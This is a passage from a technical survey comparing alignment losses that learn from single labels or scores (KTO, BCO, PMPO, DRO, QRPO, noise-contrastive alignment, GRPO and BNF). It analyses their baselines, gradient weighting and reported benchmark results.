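| Log-ratio (nats) | Value if desirable | Gradient weight |
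|---|---|---|
| −56 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| −18 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.021 |
| 22 | 0.88 | 0.010 |
| 60 | 0.997 | 0.0003 |

The push is strongest at the reference point, falls to half that strength about 18 nats away on either side, and is close to zero at 58 nats. As in DPO, it never reaches zero.

The label alone determines whether KTO pushes a response's probability up or down. A desirable response with a log-ratio far above $z_0$ still gets an upward push, but a weaker one. So $z_0$ only sets where the push starts to weaken, whereas the exact baseline, $\beta \log Z(x)$, determines which responses should gain probability.

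Ethayarajh and colleagues explain the reference point somewhat differently. If the model raises a desirable response by making all sorts of text more likely, the KL term rises too and the loss doesn't improve, which in their account forces the model to learn what makes the response good. But KTO doesn't backpropagate through $z_0$, so the loss doesn't directly push the KL term down. When $h$ and $z_0$ both rise to 10, the weight returns to its maximum of 0.025, whereas with $z_0$ still at zero it would have fallen to 0.020. The model therefore keeps receiving the same push until training raises the response's likelihood more than that of other text.

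In a second ablation, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line, which makes the push constant. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 52.6% to 6.1%, although the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell by little more than a point. The straight-line version is close to the naive loss of the previous section, and it also fails because nothing weakens the push.

A very small $\beta$ also makes a response's weight fall more slowly as its log-ratio moves away from the reference point. At $\beta = 0.01$, the log-ratio must move 176 nats before the weight halves, so the weight is almost constant for most responses. With this setting and only desirable responses, KTO is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model this way, its average score over six tests was 29.6, compared with 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

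### Noisy, hard and contradictory labels

DPO's weight on a pair shrinks only when training moves the pair in the right direction. If training has moved a pair 58 nats in the wrong direction, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ gives it a weight of 0.0997, almost the maximum. At the same $\beta$, KTO gives a desirable response 58 nats below the reference point a weight of 0.0003, so the response has almost no effect on training.

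Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because real feedback is noisy and a "desirable" response to which the model now assigns a very low probability may have the wrong label. They acknowledge that KTO may also fail to learn from correct examples that are hard to learn. To counter this, they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same response would keep 92% of the maximum weight.

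Replacing $1-\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$ in KTO's loss keeps updating the model on responses whose likelihood has moved the wrong way, as DPO does. A model trained with this change scored 11.0 points lower than standard KTO on GSM8K and 9.4 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard. The lower scores fit the idea that ignoring some examples helps, though the change also alters the size and timing of every other update.

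The filter does not work at first, because all log-ratios start at zero and KTO gives every response the same weight, however improbable or mislabelled it is. KTO ignores a response only after training on other examples has moved its log-ratio tens of nats in the wrong direction. This can happen to a long response, but a short one's log-ratio may never move that far.

Contradictory labels lead to a different result. Suppose 60% of users mark a response as good and 40% mark it as bad. If $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$, both labels carry equal weight at any given log-ratio, so the net push is always upward. The response's log-ratio keeps rising, ever more slowly, without settling at a fixed level. The same would happen with 51% approval.

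When 60% of people prefer A to B, DPO does reach a balance. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the log-ratios settles at 4.05 nats, which makes A about 58 times as probable relative to B as it was under the reference model. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as probable as A, B remains more probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues criticise DPO for this because the minority's choice wins, and they prove that a KTO update always shifts probability towards the majority's choice when the two weights are equal. But DPO's outcome is consistent with the original objective, which weighs people's preferences against the distance from the reference model. KTO gives up that balance, and Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

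### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider class that they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the class if, apart from a constant, it is a weighted average of terms of the form

$$v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio times a positive factor. The function $v$ must never decrease and must be concave for gains, and $Q$ is a distribution over responses that sets the reference point. In this notation the baseline lies in the choice of $Q$ and the brake in the shape of $v$. For KTO, $Q$ is the model itself and $v$ is the sigmoid. DPO also belongs to the class, with $Q$ placing all its weight on the rejected response and $v = \log\sigma$. So does the clipped form of PPO.

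They argue that membership partly explains why DPO works better than plain imitation, and they tested the idea with a simplified, offline version of PPO. It replaced new samples with a fixed dataset, and the reward model with dummy rewards of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. A small network attached to the model predicted the expected reward, which served as a baseline. The loss stopped raising the probability of a token in a chosen response once it reached four times the reference model's, and stopped lowering that of a token in a rejected response once it fell to a quarter. PPO normally limits this ratio to around 0.8 to 1.2, but here the reference model never changed, so the probabilities needed more room to move. Adding a KL penalty made training more stable.

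GPT-4 compared the resulting models' answers with the responses that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. Offline PPO performed as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, the largest. In most of these tests, labelling each response good or bad was enough to match a pairwise loss, without a learned reward or a loss that compares two responses. The labels did come from pairs, so each prompt still had one good and one bad response. The Llama-30B result also leaves open whether the finding holds for larger models.

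The test is less informative about the class of human-aware losses itself. The version of KTO that collapsed on BIG-Bench Hard also belongs to the class, because its value function is a rising straight line, which never decreases and is mathematically concave. Every loss in the class has a baseline, but its updates don't necessarily shrink as the reward moves away from that baseline.

### Objections to the psychological reading

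KTO follows human psychology only loosely. In prospect theory, a typical person weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, whereas the recommended weights for KTO favour gains. Prospect theory also applies $\lambda$ to any outcome below the reference point, but in KTO a desirable response carries $\lambda_D$ even while its log-ratio is below $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues note this difference and expect the two weightings to coincide only at the end of training. The flat ends of KTO's sigmoid, which slow the updates, also have no counterpart in prospect theory's value curve.

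Ethayarajh and colleagues also defend the biased estimate of $z_0$ on psychological grounds. They argue that people don't know everything a model might write either, and would judge an answer against the ones they had recently seen. That may be true, but it gives no reason to think that people's errors resemble those introduced by estimating $z_0$ from mismatched prompts and responses.

One theorem in the KTO paper is meant to explain how KTO could serve people better than a loss fitted to comparisons. According to the theorem, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the best model and the predicted comparisons unchanged but can change the values that people experience. The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards change. If the reference point is an average reward, as in the definition of human-aware losses, it shifts by the same constant and the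 values do not change.

KTO leaves out the part of prospect theory that describes how people perceive probability. People overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones, so the theory replaces objective probabilities with distorted ones. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out this omission and build the distortion into the training method. They also concede that a theory developed for money is not guaranteed to extend to text from a language model, and that measuring people's perception over so many possible outputs is infeasible.

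Other critics object to assuming any model of preferences. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) groups KTO with DPO as methods that do so, and proposes a loss for unpaired data that should converge on the distribution of preferred responses as the data grow, whatever form people's preferences take. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) adds that switching from pairs to single labels does not by itself remove the reliance on a preference model. The case of 60% approval supports these objections, since more data would only make KTO's choice of the majority response more certain. The objections don't make KTO a bad loss in practice, but the case for it has to rest on its gradient and results.

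### Later versions

The *Humanline* method modifies KTO, DPO and an online method called GRPO by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, and by clipping each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with all three methods. Training on fresh samples from the model gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of training on a fixed dataset, and the modified losses closed this gap with only the fixed data. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap fully also required clipping.

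In KTO, frequent updates to the reference model keep the log-ratios near zero, so the flat ends of the sigmoid seldom matter and clipping has to limit each token's effect instead. The loss also no longer measures distance from the original model. The results are good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for the psychology behind it, because both changes also make sense as ordinary ways to stabilise training. The GRPO version also worked on mathematics, where human perception of probability seems irrelevant. Liu and colleagues suggest that this perception may still matter because the reasoning is written in human language. Data quality remained important, and results were clearly worse on the quarter of the fixed data to which the starting model gave the lowest probability.

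Other work keeps the KTO loss and changes the estimate of $z_0$. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to improve the factual accuracy of reasoning models, uses one baseline for the whole dataset and tracks it with a moving average. This reduces the noise from small microbatches but ignores differences between prompts.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, also had to replace the log-ratio. A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills in tokens in parallel over several steps. It therefore has no left-to-right chain of probabilities to multiply, and its exact log-likelihood is impractical to compute. Their method, ELBO-KTO, instead uses the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which on average lies at or below the true log-likelihood. To estimate the ELBO for a response of $L$ tokens, they mask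 a random number $l$ of the tokens, add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the masked tokens, and multiply the sum by $L/l$. They repeat this four or eight times and average the results. The difference between the trained model's estimate and the reference model's replaces the log-ratio. Using the same random masks for both models reduces the noise in this difference, but it may still be too high or too low because each model's ELBO is only a lower bound.

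For the baseline, Jindal and colleagues average these differences over the batch, using the matched responses that Ethayarajh and colleagues had avoided. This takes no extra computation, and in effect it restores a contrast between responses by comparing each one with the others in the batch, even though they don't share a prompt. The baseline also depends on the mix of labels. In a batch of eight where desirable responses are at +10 and undesirable ones at −10, it is 0 with four of each and 5 with six desirable and two undesirable. Jindal and colleagues prove that no other constant baseline gives less sampling noise, but by the same proof the batch average plus any fixed number does equally well, so the result doesn't settle how high the baseline should be. The experiments are more persuasive, since adding the baseline raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points across three settings.

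They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on two datasets and compared its answers with those of the model before this training. GPT-4o-mini judged each pair of answers in both orders, and ties counted as half a win.

| Answers compared with LLaDA-8B-Instruct | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5, trained on pairs | 57.2% | 60.3% |
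| Desirable responses in the test data | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Undesirable responses in the test data | 47.3% | 40.0% |

A newer judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave similar figures of 63.8% and 62.2%, and no people took part in the evaluation. Jindal and colleagues acknowledge that the lead over LLaDA-1.5 is hard to interpret, because that model learned from about 350,000 pairs from other sources, while ELBO-KTO trained on data from the same collections as the test prompts. Both datasets also derive from paired comparisons, so the experiment shows that the loss works without pairs but doesn't test it on clicks from real users. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, and scores on four other tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding changed by less than one point.

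## Other losses for single labels and scores

KTO estimates its baseline from mismatched prompts and responses, and weakens its updates far from that baseline in either direction. Among the methods that make different choices, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) and Google DeepMind's PMPO learn from good-or-bad labels. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) and Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) learn from numerical scores and aim for the exact baseline, $\beta \log Z(x)$. Noise Contrastive Alignment and GRPO also use scores, but they need several responses to each prompt.

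### A classifier that bounds the DPO loss

A simple way to learn from labels is to train a classifier that predicts them. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, build the classifier from the language model. For a response with implicit reward $\beta h$, it predicts a good label with probability $\sigma(\beta h)$. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ for a good response and $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ for a bad one.

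This loss looks at one response at a time, yet it limits the DPO loss. Suppose a chosen response has implicit reward $a$ and a rejected one has implicit reward $b$. The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(a-b)$, and the classifier's loss on the two responses together is $-\log[\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b)]$. From the definition of $\sigma$,

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b)} = (1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b}) = \underbrace{1+e^{-(a-b)}}_{1/\sigma(a-b)} + e^{-a} + e^{b}.$$

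The last two terms are positive, so $\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-b) < \sigma(a-b)$ and the classifier's loss is always larger than the DPO loss. If training lowers the classifier's loss to 0.2, the DPO loss must be below 0.2.

The bound can be loose. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = -1.5$, the DPO loss is 0.31 but the classifier's loss is 1.18. Most of the difference arises because the classifier's loss penalizes the good response's negative reward, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards.

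Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a number $\delta$ from both rewards. The gap between the rewards stays the same, so the proof still holds, and the two extra terms become $e^{-(a-\delta)}$ and $e^{b-\delta}$. Their product is $e^{-(a-b)}$ for every $\delta$, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. That happens at

$$\delta = \frac{a+b}{2},$$

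halfway between the two rewards. In the example $\delta$ is −1, and the classifier's loss falls from 1.18 to 0.95.

When $\delta$ is at the midpoint, the right-hand side of the first equation becomes $(1+e^{-(a-b)/2})^2$, and the classifier's loss is $-2\log\sigma\big((a-b)/2\big)$, exactly twice the DPO loss with $\beta$ halved. With this baseline, BCO is therefore a pairwise loss, but the gap must be twice as wide as in DPO for the gradient to shrink to the same size.

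Single-label data has no pairs to take a midpoint from, so BCO uses one $\delta$ for the whole dataset. This $\delta$ is the midpoint between the average implicit reward of the good responses and that of the bad ones, smoothed over training steps. Unlike the batch average in ELBO-KTO, it doesn't shift when one label becomes more common. But it ignores differences between prompts, as KTO's baseline does.

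### Where BCO departs from KTO

BCO's baseline can be negative, whereas KTO replaces negative estimates with zero, which Jung and colleagues consider a flaw. In the three-response example from the background section, the average log-ratio at the optimum is 0.32 over the trained model's responses but −0.33 over the reference model's. The first average is a KL divergence and can't be negative, so a floor of zero fits KTO's definition of the baseline. But the responses in a fixed dataset may be closer to what the reference model would write, especially after supervised fine-tuning on that data, and a baseline of zero is too high for those responses.

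When Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO, the estimated baseline fell to zero early on. Models trained with KTO, or with the classifier loss and no shift, ended up closer to the reference model than models trained with BCO or DPO. This fits their explanation, although staying close to the reference model isn't a fault in itself.

BCO also weights examples differently from KTO. Its weight on a good response is $\beta\,\sigma(\delta - \beta h)$, which fades as the response rises above the baseline and grows towards its maximum as the response falls below it. For bad responses, the directions are reversed. BCO therefore keeps pushing on examples that have moved the wrong way, as DPO does, while KTO's weight on them gradually fades. Jung and colleagues recommend BCO for anyone who wants to treat all examples equally, but mislabeled examples then keep their full weight too.

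The evidence on this choice is mixed. The KTO variant that scored 11 points lower on GSM8K kept KTO's baseline but used the same logarithmic loss as BCO. In Jung and colleagues' chat tests, the logarithmic loss performed about as well as KTO without the shift, and better with it. So the baseline may matter more than the treatment of hard examples, at least for chat.

Unlike KTO, BCO also reaches a balance when users disagree about a response. If 60% of users approve and both labels carry equal weight, the upward and downward pushes cancel when $\sigma(\beta h - \delta) = 0.6$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this puts $h$ 4.05 nats above the baseline, the same as DPO's gap for a 60% preference. With 51% approval, it is only 0.4 nats above.

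### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

The proof of the bound pairs a good response with a bad response to the same prompt. In a log of user feedback, the two kinds of label may come from different prompts. If users mostly approve of coding answers and mostly reject legal ones, the classifier can lower its loss by raising its scores for the recorded coding answers and lowering them for the legal ones, without learning what makes a legal answer good.

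Importance weighting can correct for this. It multiplies the loss on each bad response by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{bad}}(x)},$$

the frequency of the prompt among good labels divided by its frequency among bad ones. If coding questions make up 60% of the prompts with good labels and 20% of those with bad labels, each bad coding answer gets a weight of 3. Every other bad answer gets 40/80, or 0.5. After weighting, coding questions make up 60% of both groups, and the sum of the two losses again bounds an average DPO loss over shared prompts.

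Most prompts occur only once, so nobody can count these frequencies. A second classifier can estimate them by predicting, from the prompt alone, whether the response was labeled good. If the dataset has equal numbers of both labels, the weight is the classifier's odds of "good". For coding questions it would predict 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1.

The correction gives zero weight to any kind of prompt that never receives a good label, which discards the bad labels on the prompts the model handles worst. The 2025 version of BCO does not include the weighting, and there was little need for it in that version's experiments. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, which has two scored responses per prompt, Jung and colleagues counted only the top score as good. By their figures, about 77% of prompts then had one good and one bad response, and the rest had two bad ones.

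### Learning from rejected responses alone

BCO needs both kinds of label to place its baseline. PMPO can use either kind by itself, because Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, give each its own term. Training maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

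Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning on accepted responses. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves only the loss on rejected responses and the KL term. This KL term averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the one in the RLHF objective averages over the trained model's.

The KL term is there because Abdolmaleki and colleagues want the model to imitate only the good responses that the reference model writes. Every response is either good or bad, so imitating the good ones amounts to imitating all of them, which the KL term does, and then subtracting the bad ones using the rejected responses.

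The three-response example shows what happens without it. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Suppose the only labels are rejections of A. Lowering $\log\pi_\theta(A)$ lowers A's logit by 0.5 and raises the other two by their own probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. B therefore rises faster than C, which increases its lead and makes it rise faster still. Eventually B takes nearly all the probability, even though no user has approved it.

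Adding the KL term changes the push on B's logit to

$$\pi_\theta(B) + \beta\big(0.3 - \pi_\theta(B)\big) = 0.3\beta - (\beta - 1)\,\pi_\theta(B).$$

This still grows with B's probability when $\beta$ is below 1, but shrinks with it when $\beta$ is above 1. At $\beta = 2$ the model settles at probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which is the reference model with A removed and the rest scaled up. At $\beta = 4$ it settles at 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, so A loses only part of its probability.

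In the derivation, the right $\beta$ for a prompt is 1 divided by the fraction of the reference model's responses that are bad. In the example, half are bad, so $\beta$ is 2. Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead use one value for all prompts, with a default of 2 when training on rejections alone. In their language-model tests, training on rejections was stable only with $\beta$ above $1-\alpha$, which is 1 in this case, while training on accepted responses was stable at every value they tried.

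The KL term must also cover unsampled responses. For language models, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute it exactly at each token position by summing over the whole vocabulary. They describe the need for a good estimate of the KL term as a limitation of learning from negative feedback.

PMPO's loss has no built-in baseline. The label determines whether the loss pushes a response's log-likelihood up or down, so the labelers' standard serves as the baseline. When the labels come from a numerical score, Abdolmaleki and colleagues suggest a threshold for each prompt, typically the average reward.

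Abdolmaleki and colleagues ran their clearest test of single labels on a robot arm that had to stack objects. A learned value function labeled each recorded action in 40,000 episodes as good or bad, with one action per situation. Imitating every action in a larger set of 140,000 episodes gave an average reward of 24, and imitating only the actions labeled good gave 27. Imitating the larger set while pushing the policy away from the actions labeled bad gave 77, and using all three signals gave 93. They acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong.

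They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on about 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model's ranking split them into two accepted and two rejected. Training on both accepted and rejected answers gave the fastest learning, but it also led the model to exploit errors in the reward model soonest, and GPT-4 judged that the answers got worse partway through training. Ranking four answers to one prompt is close to a paired comparison, so this test is weaker evidence about isolated labels than the robotics test.

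### Learning the baseline for each prompt

A score carries more information than a label, and Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, use it to look for the exact baseline. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, a response's reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$ equals its implicit reward. DRO trains a second network, $V(x)$, to predict $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the prompt, and penalises any mismatch between the two sides:

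$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta h\big)^2.$$

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down can serve as scores of 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of the reference model's answers to a prompt would get a thumbs-up, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start, all log-ratios are zero, and the best value for $V$ is the average reward, 0.6. As the bad answers lose probability, $V$ rises towards its exact value of 0.95. At that value, the target log-ratio is 0.5 nats for a good answer and −9.5 nats for a bad one.

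The targets depend on how hard the prompt is. If the reference model succeeds 90% of the time, a good answer's log-likelihood should rise by only 0.1 nats. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the log-likelihood should rise by 2.3 nats, which makes the answer ten times as likely. KTO initially gives the log-likelihood of a thumbs-up answer the same upward push in both cases.

The squared loss also limits how far a response's log-likelihood moves. The push on a response is proportional to its distance from the target, so it shrinks to zero at the target and reverses past it. IPO behaves the same way, but its target is a gap between two responses, whereas DRO has a target for each response.

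In ordinary reinforcement learning, a poor baseline only makes training noisier, because the model samples its own responses and the effects of adding a constant to every reward cancel out on average. Richemond and colleagues point out that this cancellation fails for a fixed dataset. If $V$ is too low, training raises the recorded responses too much, at the expense of all other responses. They prove a limit on the resulting error in log-probability that is proportional to the error in $V$ divided by $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ requires an accurate $V$.

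Learning $V$ from single responses is harder than the theory suggests. Richemond and colleagues prove that their loss has only one solution, but they assume that the data can include every response the reference model might give. If each prompt has just one recorded response, a value network could bring the loss to zero by memorising every score, with no change to the language model. DRO therefore works only to the extent that the value network learns to predict scores from general features of prompts.

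Richemond and colleagues report that DRO clearly outperformed KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. T5 is an older design with a separate encoder and decoder, and the largest model tested was much smaller than those in most later comparisons. DRO also uses a second network, so it loses some of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

### Quantile rewards

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, start from the same squared loss but calculate $Z(x)$ instead of learning it. They show that estimating it by sampling is impractical, because $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and a few responses with very high rewards dominate that average. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, most of the average comes from responses with rewards about ten standard deviations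 above the mean. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

Their solution is to change the reward. QRPO replaces a response's score with its quantile, $R_q$, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that matches or beats 80% of them has a reward of 0.8. If ties are rare, these rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model, and the average becomes an easy integral:

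$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact baseline $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so a response should gain probability only if it beats at least 77% of the reference model's responses. Its target log-ratio is $(R_q - \beta\log Z)/\beta$, and the squared loss pushes the log-ratio towards that target whether it is above or below.

| Share of reference responses matched or beaten | Target log-ratio at $\beta = 0.1$ | Target log-ratio at $\beta = 0.003$ |
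|---|---|---|
| 0% | −7.7 | −327.5 |
| 50% | −2.7 | −160.9 |
| 75% | −0.2 | −77.5 |
| 90% | 1.3 | −27.5 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 5.8 |

The highest target is $\log(1/\beta)$ nats, so at $\beta = 0.1$ no response should become more than ten times as likely as before. The downward targets can be much larger. At $\beta = 0.003$, the low setting that Matrenok and colleagues tested, the log-likelihood of a mediocre response has to fall by more than 160 nats before the loss stops lowering it. In practice training would end long before that, so the target would do almost nothing to limit how far bad responses fall.

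Estimating quantiles also requires samples, but far fewer than estimating $Z(x)$. Before training, the reference model generates between 1 and 20 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. More of these samples steadily improved the results when the training responses came from the reference model itself, but one to three were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model. Most of the stronger model's responses already scored higher than the reference model's, so extra samples added little.

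With a single sample, the quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the sampled one and 0 otherwise. QRPO then depends on comparing two responses to the same prompt, although only one of them enters the loss. Matrenok and colleagues used this setting for their main results on Magpie-Air, a dataset of answers from a stronger model.

Replacing scores with quantiles discards the size of differences. A response that narrowly beats all the samples gets the same reward as one that is far better. QRPO allows a further transformation of the quantile to restore some of this information, but the first one Matrenok and colleagues tried, the logarithm, slightly reduced performance. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels produce too many ties for the simple formula, so the calculation for them requires an estimate of how often the reference model gives a good answer to each prompt.

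Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and selected the best on a validation set. The other three methods were DPO, SimPO and REBEL. REBEL is a pairwise loss that fits the gap between two implicit rewards to the gap between two scores. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
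|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO clearly led on Llama but barely led on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO's programs passed 32.7% of test cases, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 22.3% for SimPO. Matrenok and colleagues left out KTO because it departs too far from the RLHF objective and had done worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier work. They left out DRO because it adds a second network and has no public code. The experiment therefore compares QRPO with paired methods but not with other methods for single responses.

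The results from Matrenok and colleagues also suggest that some of the benefit comes from the scores themselves. Models trained with DPO and SimPO learned to favour longer answers, while those trained with QRPO and REBEL showed much less of this bias. REBEL trains on pairs, so its weaker bias can't come from using single responses. The reward model that scored the answers was designed to discount length, and Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting its scores into preferences lost that correction.

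### Several scored answers to one prompt

If each prompt has several scored responses, those responses can supply the baseline. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with a classifier that predicts whether a response was drawn from the reference model or the optimal model. The optimal model's probability for a response is the reference model's times $e^{r/\alpha}/Z(x)$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the KL penalty, so the correct probability that the response came from the optimal model is $\sigma(r/\alpha - \log Z(x))$. As in BCO, the classifier's prediction is $\sigma(\beta h)$.

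For $K$ responses to one prompt, the resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i \log\sigma(\beta h_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\beta h_i)\Big], \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

The first term raises the probability of every response, more strongly for those with high scores, and the second lowers all the probabilities equally. The two terms balance when $\beta h_i = \log(K w_i)$, so a response gains probability if its weight is above the group average of $1/K$ and loses it if its weight is below.

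With scores of 0, 1 and 2 and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, the weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the target log-ratios are −1.31, −0.31 and 0.69. The exact values in the background section were −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. All three targets are 0.28 too low because the group contains each response once, whereas the reference model would generate the worst response half the time. Larger groups drawn from the reference model would shrink this error, and Chen and colleagues found that more responses per prompt gave better results.

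Unlike DPO, this loss sets a level for each response's log-likelihood as well as the gaps between responses. In its version for pairs, the chosen response settles at $\beta h = \log 2$, which is 6.9 nats above the reference at $\beta = 0.1$, even if it wins every comparison. DPO does not fix that level, a weakness that Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. The rejected response has no such stopping point, so the loss keeps pushing its log-likelihood down, though with a gradient that shrinks toward zero.

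However, the method can't learn from a single response. With $K = 1$, the weight is 1 whatever the score, and the target log-ratio is $\log 1 = 0$, so the method doesn't change the log-likelihood of the response, whether it is good or bad.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using four scored responses per prompt. On MT-bench, a chat test scored out of 10, their method reached 7.52, compared with 7.34 for DPO and 7.38 for DPO trained on all six possible pairs. On AlpacaEval it scored 90.3%, slightly below DPO's 90.6%. Its answers beat DPO's in 59.4% of direct comparisons. The gains from keeping the scores were modest and did not appear on every test.

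Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each prompt during training, assigns each a reward and subtracts the group's mean reward. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, the mean is 0.25, so the correct answer gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the rewards don't contribute to the update.

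A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each answer's score with the mean score of the others. The four values become 1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33, which are GRPO's differences multiplied by 4/3. Sun and colleagues show that this method has the same gradient as a squared loss that measures each answer's implicit reward and score relative to the rest of the group. The $\beta\log Z(x)$ term cancels here too.

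### The methods side by side

Only the first four methods in the table can learn from a log with one response per prompt and no further scoring. QRPO needs just one training response per prompt, but it also requires scores for the reference model's samples, so a log of clicks isn't enough.

| Method | Data needed | Baseline | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Single labels | Average log-ratio of mismatched prompts and responses, with a floor of zero | Updates fade on both sides of the baseline |
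| BCO | Single labels of both kinds | Midpoint between the average implicit rewards of good and bad responses | Updates fade only on the correct side of the baseline |
| PMPO | Single labels of either kind or both | None in the loss; the labels embody a standard | KL term, essential when all labels are negative |
| DRO | Single scores | A second network's prediction for each prompt | Squared loss; updates stop at a target and reverse beyond it |
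| QRPO | Single responses, a reward function and scored samples from the reference model | Exact value of $\beta\log Z$ for quantile rewards | Squared loss with a fixed target for each response |
| Noise Contrastive Alignment | Several scored responses per prompt | Average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the group | An opposing term that lowers every response |
| GRPO | Several newly sampled and scored responses per prompt | Mean reward of the group | Clipped probability ratios and a KL penalty |

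## A loss that limits the push on each token

KTO, BCO and DRO weaken their updates according to the log-ratio of a whole response. Mao and colleagues' Bidirectional Negative Feedback (BNF) loss does this separately for each token. Its baseline is the reference model's probability for the same token in the same position, so it needs neither a second response nor an estimate of $\beta \log Z(x)$.

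In engineering, negative feedback means that a change weakens its own cause. The naive loss has this property only when it raises a token's likelihood. Mao and colleagues designed BNF to have it when lowering the likelihood too.

### A target that moves with the model

Fine-tuning normally uses cross-entropy, which compares the model's probabilities at each position with a target distribution. The target is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for every other token. BNF keeps the cross-entropy and changes the target. For one response, the loss is

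$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BNF}} = -\frac{s}{|y|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} f_i(t)\,\log\pi_\theta(t \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $s$ is +1 for a desirable response and −1 for an undesirable one, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $t$ runs over the whole vocabulary. With the ordinary target in place of $f_i$, this would be the naive loss divided by length.

Let $p$ be the trained model's probability for the token that the response contains at position $i$, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's. The target is

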